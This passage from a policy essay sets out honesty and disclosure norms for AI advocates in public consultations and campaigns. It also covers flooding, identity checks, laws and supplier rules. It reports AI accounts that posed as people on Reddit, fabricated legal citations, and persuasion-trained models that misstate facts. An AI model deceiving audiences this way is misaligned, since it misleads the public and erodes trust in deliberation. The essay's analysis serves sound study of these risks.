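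McKenna thinks AI persuaders differ from human ones in scale and control. Once somebody has the resources to build a persuasive AI system, running it for millions of people is fairly easy, so a few powerful actors could dominate what he calls the "marketplace of arguments". His survey of the evidence found AI systems roughly as persuasive as people. AI systems have since beaten elite debaters, but his worry didn't depend on their being more persuasive than people.

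Norms of conduct cannot remove this worry, because one company could pay for a million conversations in which its agent follows every norm. The definition does help identify what can go wrong within a single conversation. If a listener gives in because of the length of a list of claims rather than its content, the advocate has not rationally persuaded them, even if every claim was true.

### What a lawyer owes a court

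Lawyers argue for their clients regardless of their private views, but they still owe the court some honesty. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most US states have adopted in some form, forbids lawyers to make statements to a court or offer evidence that they know to be false. A lawyer who later discovers that a statement or piece of evidence was false must correct it if it matters to the case. Lawyers must also disclose binding legal authority that directly contradicts their client's position if the other side has missed it. These duties override client confidentiality.

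A lawyer usually doesn't have to volunteer unfavourable facts, such as a noise survey that hurts a developer's case, because the other side can demand documents and cross-examine witnesses. But when only one side appears before the judge, the lawyer must reveal every material fact, including the damaging ones. A campaign's AI agent texting a voter is in much the same position, since nobody in the conversation speaks for the other candidate.

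Candour also depends on a judge who can question advocates and punish false answers. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and then stood by them. A resident who sends a planning committee an invented case has no licence to lose, and the officer reading it may not have time to check it. A companion rule extends most of these duties to lawyers who address official hearings held by legislatures and government agencies, and requires them to disclose that they represent a client. It doesn't bind the lobbyists, residents or software agents at the same hearing.

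### Say that it is an AI and for whom it speaks

Under a disclosure norm, an advocate says that it is an AI system and whom it represents before it starts to argue, and says so again to anyone who asks. It never claims to be human or to have had an experience.

The norm addresses agents that pose as many different people or claim experiences they never had. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from the covert AI accounts that the Zurich researchers ran on Reddit. The accounts claimed an identity or background in 42.9% of the comments and appealed to personal experience as authority in 64.7%. An agent that has said it is software cannot credibly claim to work as a trauma counsellor. It can still describe its principal's experience if it says whose experience it is. If 200 messages name the same principal, an official can count them as one principal's view.

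Jaidka and Ahmed doubt that disclosure alone would be enough, because the accounts had other ways of seeming credible, such as citing outside sources more often than human commenters did (in about three-quarters of their comments). The experiment on AI labels supports this doubt, so disclosure probably won't make audiences harder to persuade. But it tells them whose interests the agent serves and whom to hold responsible, which is useful even if the argument convinces them.

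Naming the principal also has drawbacks. A tenant may not want to be named as opposing a scheme that their landlord supports. A forum could address this by checking the tenant's identity without publishing it. It is harder to stop people from dismissing a correct point because of whom the advocate represents, as some did when researchers told them that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party.

### Assert nothing it has reason to think false

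One norm is that an AI advocate should make a factual claim only when it has grounds it could show the audience. If the claim turns out to be wrong, the advocate should tell the same audience so.

This asks for more than the lawyer's duty, which covers only what the lawyer knows to be false. When a language model produces a fake citation, it may be unclear whether the model knew it was fake. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a standard that doesn't depend on settling this. It distinguishes honesty, which means saying what one believes, from truthfulness, which means not saying what is false. It wants AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. An agent would fail this test if it cited a court case without looking it up in a public database, but it could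 repeat its principal's account of last night's noise if it said whose account it was.

Evans and colleagues suggest that some institutions could test AI systems before release and others could rule on disputed statements afterwards. They think society can reasonably expect more truthfulness from AI systems than from people. It is hard to prove that a person meant to lie, and policing everyday talk would be oppressive, but a developer can test a model on thousands of statements and correct every copy at once.

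An AI advocate seems to lose very little persuasiveness by following a norm of truthfulness. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive. But models trained or selected to win over an audience have started to misstate facts even when told to be truthful, so a vendor would have to instruct its agents to be truthful and also check what they say after training.

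Deciding who judges what is false is a harder problem. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay that supports training models to be truthful, warns that even a careful attempt to do so could lock in existing biases and assumptions. A minority view that later proves right often looks like an error at first. Evans and colleagues themselves worried that governments or companies could capture the institutions that judge truthfulness.

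Advocates can stay truthful in a dispute partly by making claims about the evidence. A residents' agent could say that its principals measured 45 decibels on three nights and that the developer's consultant disputes their method. Both statements are true whoever is right about the noise. But agents could abuse this norm if they were allowed to repeat anything that somebody had once said, so the audience also needs to be able to see the measurements.

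### Reveal serious evidence against its side

Evidence matters here if it would substantially change a reasonable audience's conclusion and the opponent either lacks it or is not there to present it. An advocate would not have to make its opponent's whole case or repeat a report that both sides already have.

This norm addresses selective sharing, the method the tobacco companies used. It would also penalize concealment, which leads rivals to reveal more in Kartik and colleagues' model. Openness may hurt advocates less than they fear. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) combined the results of many experiments. Messages that mentioned and refuted an opposing argument were slightly more persuasive on average than messages that ignored it, while messages that mentioned it without refuting it were slightly less persuasive. An advocate therefore has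 a selfish reason to reveal evidence it can answer, and the norm is needed mainly for evidence it can't.

A principal who would have to disclose unfavorable evidence may avoid gathering it or keep it from the agent. A developer might decide not to commission a noise survey, for example. Kartik and colleagues' model leaves this out, because it fixes each advocate's chance of having evidence. To discourage this, an agent could say what it searched, what its principal gave it and which obvious records it has not seen. A committee that reads "the developer has not surveyed noise at night" can then ask for that survey. If the agent withholds a document because it contains trade secrets, it could at least disclose that it is doing so and say what the document is about.

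### Keep to a length and pace the audience can check

An AI advocate should make no more claims than its audience has time to check, give a source for each, and wait for a reply before adding more. The AI systems that out-persuaded expert debaters made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation. A listener who needed three minutes to look up each claim would take almost two hours to check them all.

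The same AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to roughly their speed and message length. This is the best evidence that the norm would have an effect, and campaigns would resist the norm because they would lose that advantage.

Software can enforce limits on pace more easily than most of the other norms. *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a tool in which a person discusses a topic with two AI agents while a third moderates. The tool follows a proposal for "reasonable parrots", AI systems that argue according to principles of relevance, responsibility and freedom. No agent may speak twice in a row, and the person gets a turn at least once every three turns. At first the moderator could not apply all the turn-taking rules reliably, so the developers wrote some of them into the program. All twelve people who tried the tool said it helped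 them consider several perspectives, but the sample was small and the study did not test whether their judgement improved.

Tight length limits can favour falsehood, because a false claim made in one sentence may take a page to refute. To deal with this, an advocate could give a short summary and expand whichever part the opponent or audience chooses, much as debaters do in Irving and colleagues' proposal. This works unless the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a faulty step nobody can find.

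### Answer the opponent's best argument

Rival agents that text voters separately never have to reply to each other. One norm would require each agent to state the other side's strongest argument in terms that side would accept, and then answer it or concede it.

The idea that advocates should answer the other side's best argument has a long history in the study of argument. Turkstra and colleagues based their agents' instructions partly on pragma-dialectics, a theory by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst that treats argument as a joint attempt to resolve a disagreement. Two of its rules are that an attack must address the position the other side actually took, and that anyone who puts forward a position must defend it when asked. O'Keefe's results suggest that advocates would not lose by following the norm when they have a good answer. AI debates, in which each side replies to the other,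 have also corrected more people than they misled. Neither finding shows the effect of answering the best argument instead of an easier one.

An AI advocate allowed to choose the other side's "best" argument will choose one it can beat. Answering that argument could do more harm than saying nothing. Psychologists have found that hearing a weakened argument refuted can make people more resistant to the full version later, an effect they call inoculation. A campaign's agent could use this effect to make voters resistant to a true claim before the other side makes it.

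The opponent should therefore choose which of its arguments an AI advocate has to answer. Each side could publish a short statement of its main argument, and the other side's agent would have to quote it before replying. If one side consists of 3,000 objectors who disagree about what matters most, someone would still have to select their main argument, and counting the concerns that residents had raised themselves would be a reasonable way to do it.

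### Stay within what the principal believes

An AI advocate would use only reasons that its principal holds, or has read and adopted. The principal could see, change or withdraw anything the advocate said. A company or campaign holds a reason if the organisation has decided to endorse it.

The resident's chatbot broke this norm when it added flood risk and heritage to an objection about something else. Giving people the right to correct their agents does not seem to be enough, since few Habermolt users ever corrected theirs. Asking for approval before the agent sends anything would help more, although people approve things they haven't read.

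People hire lawyers partly to find arguments they could never have thought of. An AI agent can do the same for a resident commenting on a planning application, for example by finding that the site may flood. A rule limiting the agent to the resident's own points would exclude such findings and hurt the residents who know least about planning. The agent can include a point without attributing it to the resident, by beginning the submission with the resident's own concerns and listing its own findings separately. The planning officer could then look into the flooding without thinking it was the resident's main worry.

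A texting agent holds thousands of conversations, and no candidate could approve every reply. The candidate could instead approve a set of positions in advance, and the agent would tell voters when a question fell outside them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The two companies publish documents on how their models should behave. These documents cover some of the norms for AI advocates and leave customers a good deal of freedom.

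OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Users and companies that build on the model can override many of the rules, but nobody can override a "root" rule. One root rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. The model may write a candidate's speech for a general audience, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. If a user says he is a father of two and asks the model to change his vote, it should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. Tailoring added less than a point to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so an honest campaign would lose little by obeying the rule.

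OpenAI says its models should treat political questions objectively by default. A model should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. It should also argue one side on request. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, and the model should simply write it. A developer can also have the model answer every user as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction.

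The *Model Spec*'s rule against lying protects third parties as well as users. It also covers deliberately withholding facts that would materially change someone's understanding. This part of the rule comes close to the norm on adverse evidence, but it is only a default that a developer or user can override with an explicit instruction. The model also keeps developers' instructions confidential unless told otherwise, so an agent could decline to disclose its principal's instructions.

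OpenAI's usage policies are stricter than its instructions to the model. According to the *Model Spec*, the policies forbid using OpenAI's models for political campaigning and lobbying. Jaidka and Ahmed report that the policies also require customers to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. Whether a campaign can use an agent built on these models therefore depends largely on enforcement.

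OpenAI later revised the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, and none concern political persuasion. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, its own instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT.

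*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) relies more on the model's judgement, but Anthropic prefers firm rules where mistakes would be very serious, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate it. Under the constitution, Claude should not tell even white lies or influence people by bypassing their reasoning. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and keep its opinions to itself, but it should make a good case for most positions when asked. It should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know.

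A persuasive essay written on request does not break these honesty rules, because they apply only to what Claude sincerely asserts. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, mentions Anthropic's term for the exception, "performative assertions", which include playing devil's advocate. The exception makes sense for the person who asked for the essay and knows it is one-sided. But in public deliberation, that person often passes the essay on to someone who doesn't know this. A planning officer who mistakes it for a sincere report gets little protection from either company's rules.

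Models also don't always follow the rules they have. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% for following Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models were better at presenting varied political opinions. These models are now old, and newer ones might score differently.

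### When the principal wants something hidden

Suppose a developer's agent finds a survey showing that the site will break the noise limit, and the developer tells it to leave the survey out. The agent could obey, refuse to argue the point, or send the survey to the council.

Sending the survey to the council would help it once. Afterwards, principals would stop giving their agents anything damaging, and the agents would repeat false claims with no way of knowing they were false. The agent might also have misread the survey, and a public forum has no judge who could settle the matter before the developer suffered for it. It seems better as a rule for the agent to refuse to say that the site will be quiet and to tell the developer why. The developer could still make the claim in person and answer for it. The council would lose something by not seeing the survey, but a forum could reduce that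 loss by having agents list the subjects on which they had declined to argue.

Agents would be fairer to their principals if they explained these limits before anyone confided in them. An agent's duty to the audience should cover only facts and fair procedure. If residents think their town should not have to put up with the noise for the sake of the economy, their agent should make the best case for that view and has no duty to weaken it.

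Each duty to the audience gives the supplier more power over the principal, because the supplier's model determines which evidence counts as serious. Disclosure and the correction of false claims suit firm rules under Anthropic's test for when to prefer rules, because principals have obvious reasons to talk a model out of these duties and other people can check whether it complied. Recognising the other side's best argument takes judgement, which is another reason to let the other side name it.

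### When only one side shows restraint

A campaign that followed all six norms could lose to one that followed none, but some norms hurt a campaign's chances much less than others. Telling the truth, disclosing that the advocate is an AI and refuting the opponent's argument seem to do little harm, so a campaign could adopt these three right away without waiting for its rival to do the same.

No campaign in a close race would want to be the only one to limit the length of its arguments, because it would give up the advantage of speed. A principal could lose the whole dispute by revealing a decisive piece of evidence. Norms that limit length or require disclosure will probably hold only if a forum imposes them on both sides at once.

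Reputation could offset some of an honest agent's disadvantage, but only if audiences learned which agents had been right, as some students did in Jones and colleagues' experiment. A town debating a data centre, for example, would find out how loud it is too late to reward the agent that told the truth about the noise.

### One exchange under the norms

In an invented example, a developer proposes a data centre with a night-time noise limit of 42 decibels at the nearest homes. The developer's agent begins by saying that it is an AI system arguing for the developer. It then claims that the site will produce 38 decibels at night, employ 60 people, and run on gas turbines for 18 months until the grid connection is ready, and it gives a source for each claim.

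The 38-decibel figure is accurate, but it assumes that the turbines are off. The developer has a second calculation with them running, which gives 44 decibels. The residents don't have the noise model and can't work this out, so the agent has to disclose the second figure. An agent that merely avoided false statements could have given only the first, and the committee would probably have concluded that noise was not a problem.

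The residents' agent says that it is an AI system speaking for 40 households that have read and approved its text. Their main argument is that the turbines would break the limit for 18 months, and for longer if the grid connection is late. The agent quotes the developer's best argument, the 60 jobs, and accepts the number. It replies that the households want quieter turbines and have not asked the council to refuse the scheme. In a separate list, it notes that part of the site lies in a flood zone, which it found in public records and none of the households had mentioned.

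The developer's agent responds to the point about the turbines by saying that the developer will build a barrier, which should reduce the noise by 3 decibels, to 41. The residents' agent asks where that figure comes from. The developer's agent replies that it comes from the manufacturer's brochure and that nobody has measured the barrier's effect with these turbines.

The whole exchange would fit on about two pages. It has narrowed the argument about noise to whether the barrier will reduce the level by at least 2 decibels. The committee could ask for a test, or forbid the turbines to run at night until measurements at the nearest homes are 42 decibels or below. The residents could still rely on that condition if the grid connection is late. The agents have not settled whether 60 jobs are worth 18 months of turbine noise just under the limit, and the committee would have to decide that for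 itself.

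## Rules for forums, campaigns and the companies that supply the models

The agents in the invented exchange kept to two pages because both followed the norms. Either side could have improved its chances by being the only one to break them, for example by sending the committee 500 more submissions. Norms for individual advocates therefore need institutions that give advocates a reason to follow them.

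### Why neither side holds back alone

Suppose winning a planning dispute is worth 10 points to each side. Each side can submit one short, checked case or flood the committee with hundreds of long submissions, which costs 1 point. If both do the same, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one floods, its chance rises to 80%. Their expected points are:

| | Developer shows restraint | Developer floods |
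|---|---|---|
| Residents show restraint | Residents 5, developer 5 | Residents 2, developer 7 |
| Residents flood | Residents 7, developer 2 | Residents 4, developer 4 |

The residents and the developer each gain 2 points by flooding, whatever the other does. Both therefore flood and get 4 points each, instead of the 5 they would each get if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the burden on the committee, which has to read everything.

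AI changes the game by reducing the staff time that flooding takes. If flooding took staff time worth 4 points, a side that flooded alone would get 4 points instead of 5, so neither side would flood.

Lazar and Cuéllar point out in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025) that if a tool gives one side an unfair advantage in an election, the other side will use it in the next. In the game, this also restores the balance, but both sides end up paying for floods that cancel out.

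A forum can discourage flooding by making it less effective. If a side that flooded alone raised its chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, it would gain half a point but lose a full point on the flood itself, so both sides would do better to hold back. Penalties can also work, but they must be large if officials catch few floods. If they catch one in five, the penalty must exceed the 10 points at stake in the dispute.

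Rivals who meet repeatedly can also restrain each other by threatening to flood in every later dispute. With these payoffs, the threat works only if each dispute has at least a two-in-three chance of being followed by another. Political parties meet that condition, but a residents' group may face a particular developer only once. Each side must also know who flooded, and the residents of Llanrumney could not establish who was behind one Facebook account.

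Limiting AI submissions is not always fair. Suppose the developer's consultants give it a 70% chance of winning when both sides hold back, so the residents expect only 3 points. If mass AI submissions from both sides evened the odds, the residents would expect 4. They would then have good reason to oppose a limit that the developer welcomed, unless the council also offered them help such as free planning advice.

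### What officials have done about floods

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which covers much of the Los Angeles area, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters and furnaces. The board normally receives a handful of comments on an agenda item. It had received more than 20,000 opposing these rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation.

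Staff became suspicious and contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three said they had not written. Five replies are too few to judge 20,000 comments by. Even if they were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who had not written could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

AI's role in the campaign is also unclear. CiviClick's software helps write individual letters, but impersonating people doesn't require AI. The consultant behind the campaign said it had helped residents voice their concerns easily. The comments may not have decided the vote. About 250 people joined the board meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. State lawmakers later asked California's attorney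 general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for similar surges in 12 countries. They searched 2,288 government services and found 84 possible cases, including public consultations in Britain, Germany and Japan. They included a case only if officials or a reputable outside source had linked the surge to AI. Officials had done so in 58 of the cases. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the surges, some of which began before ChatGPT existed.

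Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, so limiting the number of submissions would leave much of the problem in place. In almost all the cases, people used a chatbot to write text and then submitted it themselves, so blocking automated visitors would not have stopped them.

Officials responded in just over half of the cases. In a quarter of all cases, they introduced AI tools, for example to analyse public comments. Japanese officials blocked some submissions to an energy consultation by internet address, and authorities in both Germany and Japan dismissed consultation responses in batches. These measures appeared to work, and the strain was modest compared with earlier mass-comment campaigns. But Schmitz and his co-authors warn that the quickest measures, such as fees, caps and mandatory in-person appointments, put off poorer and less digitally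 skilled people most. Dismissing responses in batches can also discard the one comment with new information.

Public comment counts can be inflated without AI or mass submissions. Until September 2026, the comment form on Regulations.gov, the US government's consultation website, asked people attaching a file how many people or organisations it represented. The site added the number they entered, up to 999,999, to the public count, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised the count for one consultation from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the real number was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site fixed this by removing the question.

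### Checking that commenters are real people

The most direct defence against false crowds is proof of personhood, which requires each participant to show that they are a real and distinct person. Schmitz and his co-authors recommend building digital identity checks into the services most exposed to flooding, partly because a forum cannot enforce a limit per person unless it can tell participants apart. The South Coast district is considering human verification for all comments.

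Checking that a person exists does not show that they wrote the comment sent in their name. The people who denied writing to the South Coast district were real, so the comments would have passed a check of names and addresses. The district would have had to ask each person to confirm the comment. But only about 3% of the people it contacted replied, so counting only confirmed comments might also have discarded many genuine ones. A confirmation request sent within minutes of a comment would probably get more replies than an inquiry from a cybersecurity team.

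Schroeder and colleagues list further problems with proof of personhood: millions of people have no formal identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Planners interviewed by Planning Magazine suggested asking only for a postcode, or verifying people and then letting them comment anonymously. A postcode is easy to give but also easy to fake, and the second option still requires people to trust whoever holds the list of verified people.

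Proof of personhood also does not show who wrote the argument. The resident who sent more than 500 emails about a Midlands housing scheme would have passed any identity check.

### Limiting submissions per person

arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, had a similar problem. In September 2024 it received 20,569 submissions. Two years later the figure was 40,363, and arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators had to deal with almost 9,000 support tickets in a month. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI.

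Submissions then rose to about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has one more day than September, and the daily rate rose only from about 1,345 to 1,355. One month isn't enough to tell whether the cap slowed the growth.

The cap applies to whoever submits a paper, not to all its authors, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them. A cap also doesn't limit growth that comes from many people each submitting one paper.

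In a planning consultation, a cap of two submissions per person would have stopped the resident who sent 500 emails, but not 3,000 residents who each sent one long objection written by the same chatbot. A council would also need a length limit that still lets people add evidence when an officer asks for it.

### Counting arguments and people separately

A forum can reduce the advantage of sending many submissions by grouping those that make the same argument and listing that argument once. This suits English planning, where repeating an argument officially adds no weight to it. The forum could show how many verified people had raised each point and link to their original comments, so that anybody could check whether the grouping had hidden a new argument. Rival campaigns could respond by inventing hundreds of minor variations on an argument, and the grouping software makes mistakes, as Greenwich's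 officers found.

But elected officials also want to know how many people care, and how much. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public engagement relies on "some friction, some effort". A hundred handwritten letters used to be good evidence of strong feeling, but a hundred letters are much weaker evidence if an agent can write each one in seconds.

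A council could get a better measure by inviting a random sample of residents to hear both sides, as Deliberative Polls do. With 500 participants, the share supporting a proposal would be accurate to within about 4.4 percentage points, if everyone invited were equally likely to accept. A campaign could create a million fake residents without getting any of them invited. It could still try to persuade the real participants, so the council would have to keep their names private until the discussion ended.

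A random sample can easily miss the people most affected. If 100 people live beside a proposed data centre in a town of 50,000, a sample of 500 residents would include one of them on average. The council would still need open comments to learn what those neighbours know about the site, and could use the sample to judge wider opinion.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Under these rules, people would learn that a texting agent was a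 machine, but not which side it was arguing for. A campaign could also avoid labelling an AI-written article by having an editor review it and take responsibility for it.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires every political advert to carry a label and say who paid for it, how much they paid, and which election or legislative process it concerns. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target adverts online. It covers paid campaigns to influence legislation as well as votes, so it could plausibly apply to a company that pays for AI agents to argue its case. It doesn't cover people expressing their own political opinions, so a resident's chatbot-written objection would normally fall outside it.

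The United States relies more on state laws. California's bot law forbids using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity with the aim of deceiving them to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A texting agent that introduces itself as a virtual assistant complies. The law does not cover comments to a regulator, so it probably would not have applied to the South Coast campaign even if bots had written every message.

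California has also tried to regulate deceptive AI content in campaigns. *SB 1159* (2026), a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes three laws from 2024. One requires campaigns to disclose AI-altered material. Another would have made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, and the third would have banned people from distributing certain deceptive election content, but legal challenges have blocked both. A federal judge found that the ban on distribution violated the First Amendment.

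In September 2026, California adopted a law that excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment, request records or take part in public meetings (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own submissions if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, so this one was probably not yet in force in December 2026.

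According to the legislative analysis, no agency had been treating AI systems as people, so the effect of the new definition is unclear. The ban on impersonation is more useful, but the section that creates it sets no penalty and covers only impersonation with AI. Someone who forged 20,000 comments with an ordinary mail-merge program would have to be pursued under a different law.

### Free speech, privacy and proof

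Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the California bill. They argued that it gave officials no clear way to decide whether AI had written a comment. An agency could wrongly declare that a troublesome critic was a machine, then refuse their request for records or leave out their comment. To decide accurately, it might have to question people about how they wrote their submissions, which could discourage them from taking part. California also allows people to comment at local meetings without giving their real name, and an identity check could remove that protection.

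In response, lawmakers added the exception for people who use AI to help with their own submissions, including people with disabilities. But officials still have to decide what volume is ordinary. A journalist who uses AI to send the same records request to hundreds of agencies could look much like a campaign trying to overwhelm them.

Detection is unlikely to settle such cases because a written comment usually carries no reliable mark of its origin. The law lets agencies use the verification tools that California requires large AI companies to provide, but the legislative analysis describes these as tools for images, video and audio. Simon and colleagues reported that engineers had made some progress on standards for cryptographically signing images and video, but that nothing similar existed for text.

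Rules that don't depend on detecting AI avoid most of these objections. An agency can ask a named person whether they authorised a comment without asking how they wrote it, and it can limit the length of every submission. Such rules treat a wealthy organisation's human staff and a resident's chatbot alike. They still restrict speech to some extent, but a two-page limit for everyone is much easier to defend than an official's judgement about whether a comment sounds machine-written.

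### When suppliers ban campaigning

Suppliers can restrict the use of their models without new laws. OpenAI bans the use of its models for campaigning and lobbying, but American campaigns still held tens of thousands of AI conversations with voters in 2026. The campaigns' vendors may have used models whose suppliers permit this, or models that anyone can download and run. A supplier may also have failed to notice that a vendor was breaking its rules. A voter who receives a text cannot tell which of these happened.

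A ban by one supplier has the same weakness as restraint by one campaign, because customers can go to a competitor. It may also do the most harm to people who obey it. If a company strictly banned lobbying, a residents' group might lose help with a letter to its council while a covert operation kept using a downloaded model.

Enforcement also reduces customers' privacy. OpenAI can ban covert propaganda operations because it can examine how its customers use its models. To find every prohibited campaign, a supplier would have to search its customers' conversations for political activity, and many people would object to that more than to the campaigning. A narrower rule against impersonation and hidden sponsors would interfere with fewer lawful users, especially if every supplier had to follow it.

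### Agents that work for their users

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, would rather change who controls the agents. They define "platform agents" as agents that technology companies control and run in their own interests. Such an agent could choose which news to show its user, how to present it, and which actions to discourage. "Agent advocates" would serve only their users and run on the user's own device or an encrypted private server. These advocates include agents that shop or manage email as well as ones that argue in public.

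Open models, which anyone can download and run, would make this easier, since no company could withdraw them or change whose interests they serve. Kapoor and colleagues also want governments to fund public models and affordable computing power, and to stop platforms from blocking users' own agents. Lazar and Cuéllar add that citizens don't need the most powerful systems, only ones that are good enough and cheap enough for everyone to use.

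Users would still need a way to trust other people's agents. Kapoor and colleagues propose credentials that describe what an agent can do and link it, probably anonymously, to a person or company that can answer for its actions. A forum could use these credentials to recognise messages from the same person or company without publishing a name. Users could also tell their agents to deal only with agents of similar ability, which might discourage an arms race.

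Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's agent, that companies may start out serving users and later change course, that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to make an agent loyal. They reply that even partial progress would reduce the platforms' power, and that agents can help people switch services by moving between platforms for them.

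However, user control does not solve the restraint game, because an agent that serves only its user will flood a consultation whenever flooding helps that user. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their proposal leaves such collective problems unsolved, so forums would still need their own limits.

### Equal service and public models

Most people will probably keep using agents that depend on a large supplier, which could quietly weaken one side of a debate. To address this danger, the law could require suppliers to serve all lawful positions equally. A model that helps a developer argue for a data centre, for example, would have to help residents argue against it just as well.

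The duty would have to separate positions from factual claims. A model should help someone argue against compulsory vaccination, but it should not have to invent evidence that vaccines cause autism. Some cases are harder to classify, and a supplier could avoid the duty by calling an unwelcome position misinformation.

An auditor could check whether a model serves both sides equally by having it argue each side of many disputes before the same judges. If a hidden handicap cut one side's success rate from 50% to 45%, the auditor would need about 1,600 trials per side to have an 80% chance of detecting it. AI judges make that many trials practical, but they have biases of their own, and a position may also lose more often because the case for it is weaker. The auditor would learn more by comparing the model with several competitors on the same disputes.

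Suppliers could object that a rule requiring equal service forces them to produce speech they disagree with. This objection is stronger for a small company that openly builds a model for one cause than for a supplier whose general-purpose model serves both sides of most disputes. A law could exempt partisan models if customers knew they were partisan.

A public model would give people an alternative if private suppliers refused to help them. But governments also take sides in public disputes. A national government that wants more data centres, for example, would have an interest in how its model helped people object to them. Kapoor and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chinese open models, which must comply with the Communist Party's rules. A public model would therefore need an independent body to run it, published rules on what it may refuse, and the same audits as its private competitors.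 If the model were also open, a residents' group could keep using a copy after the government changed its mind.
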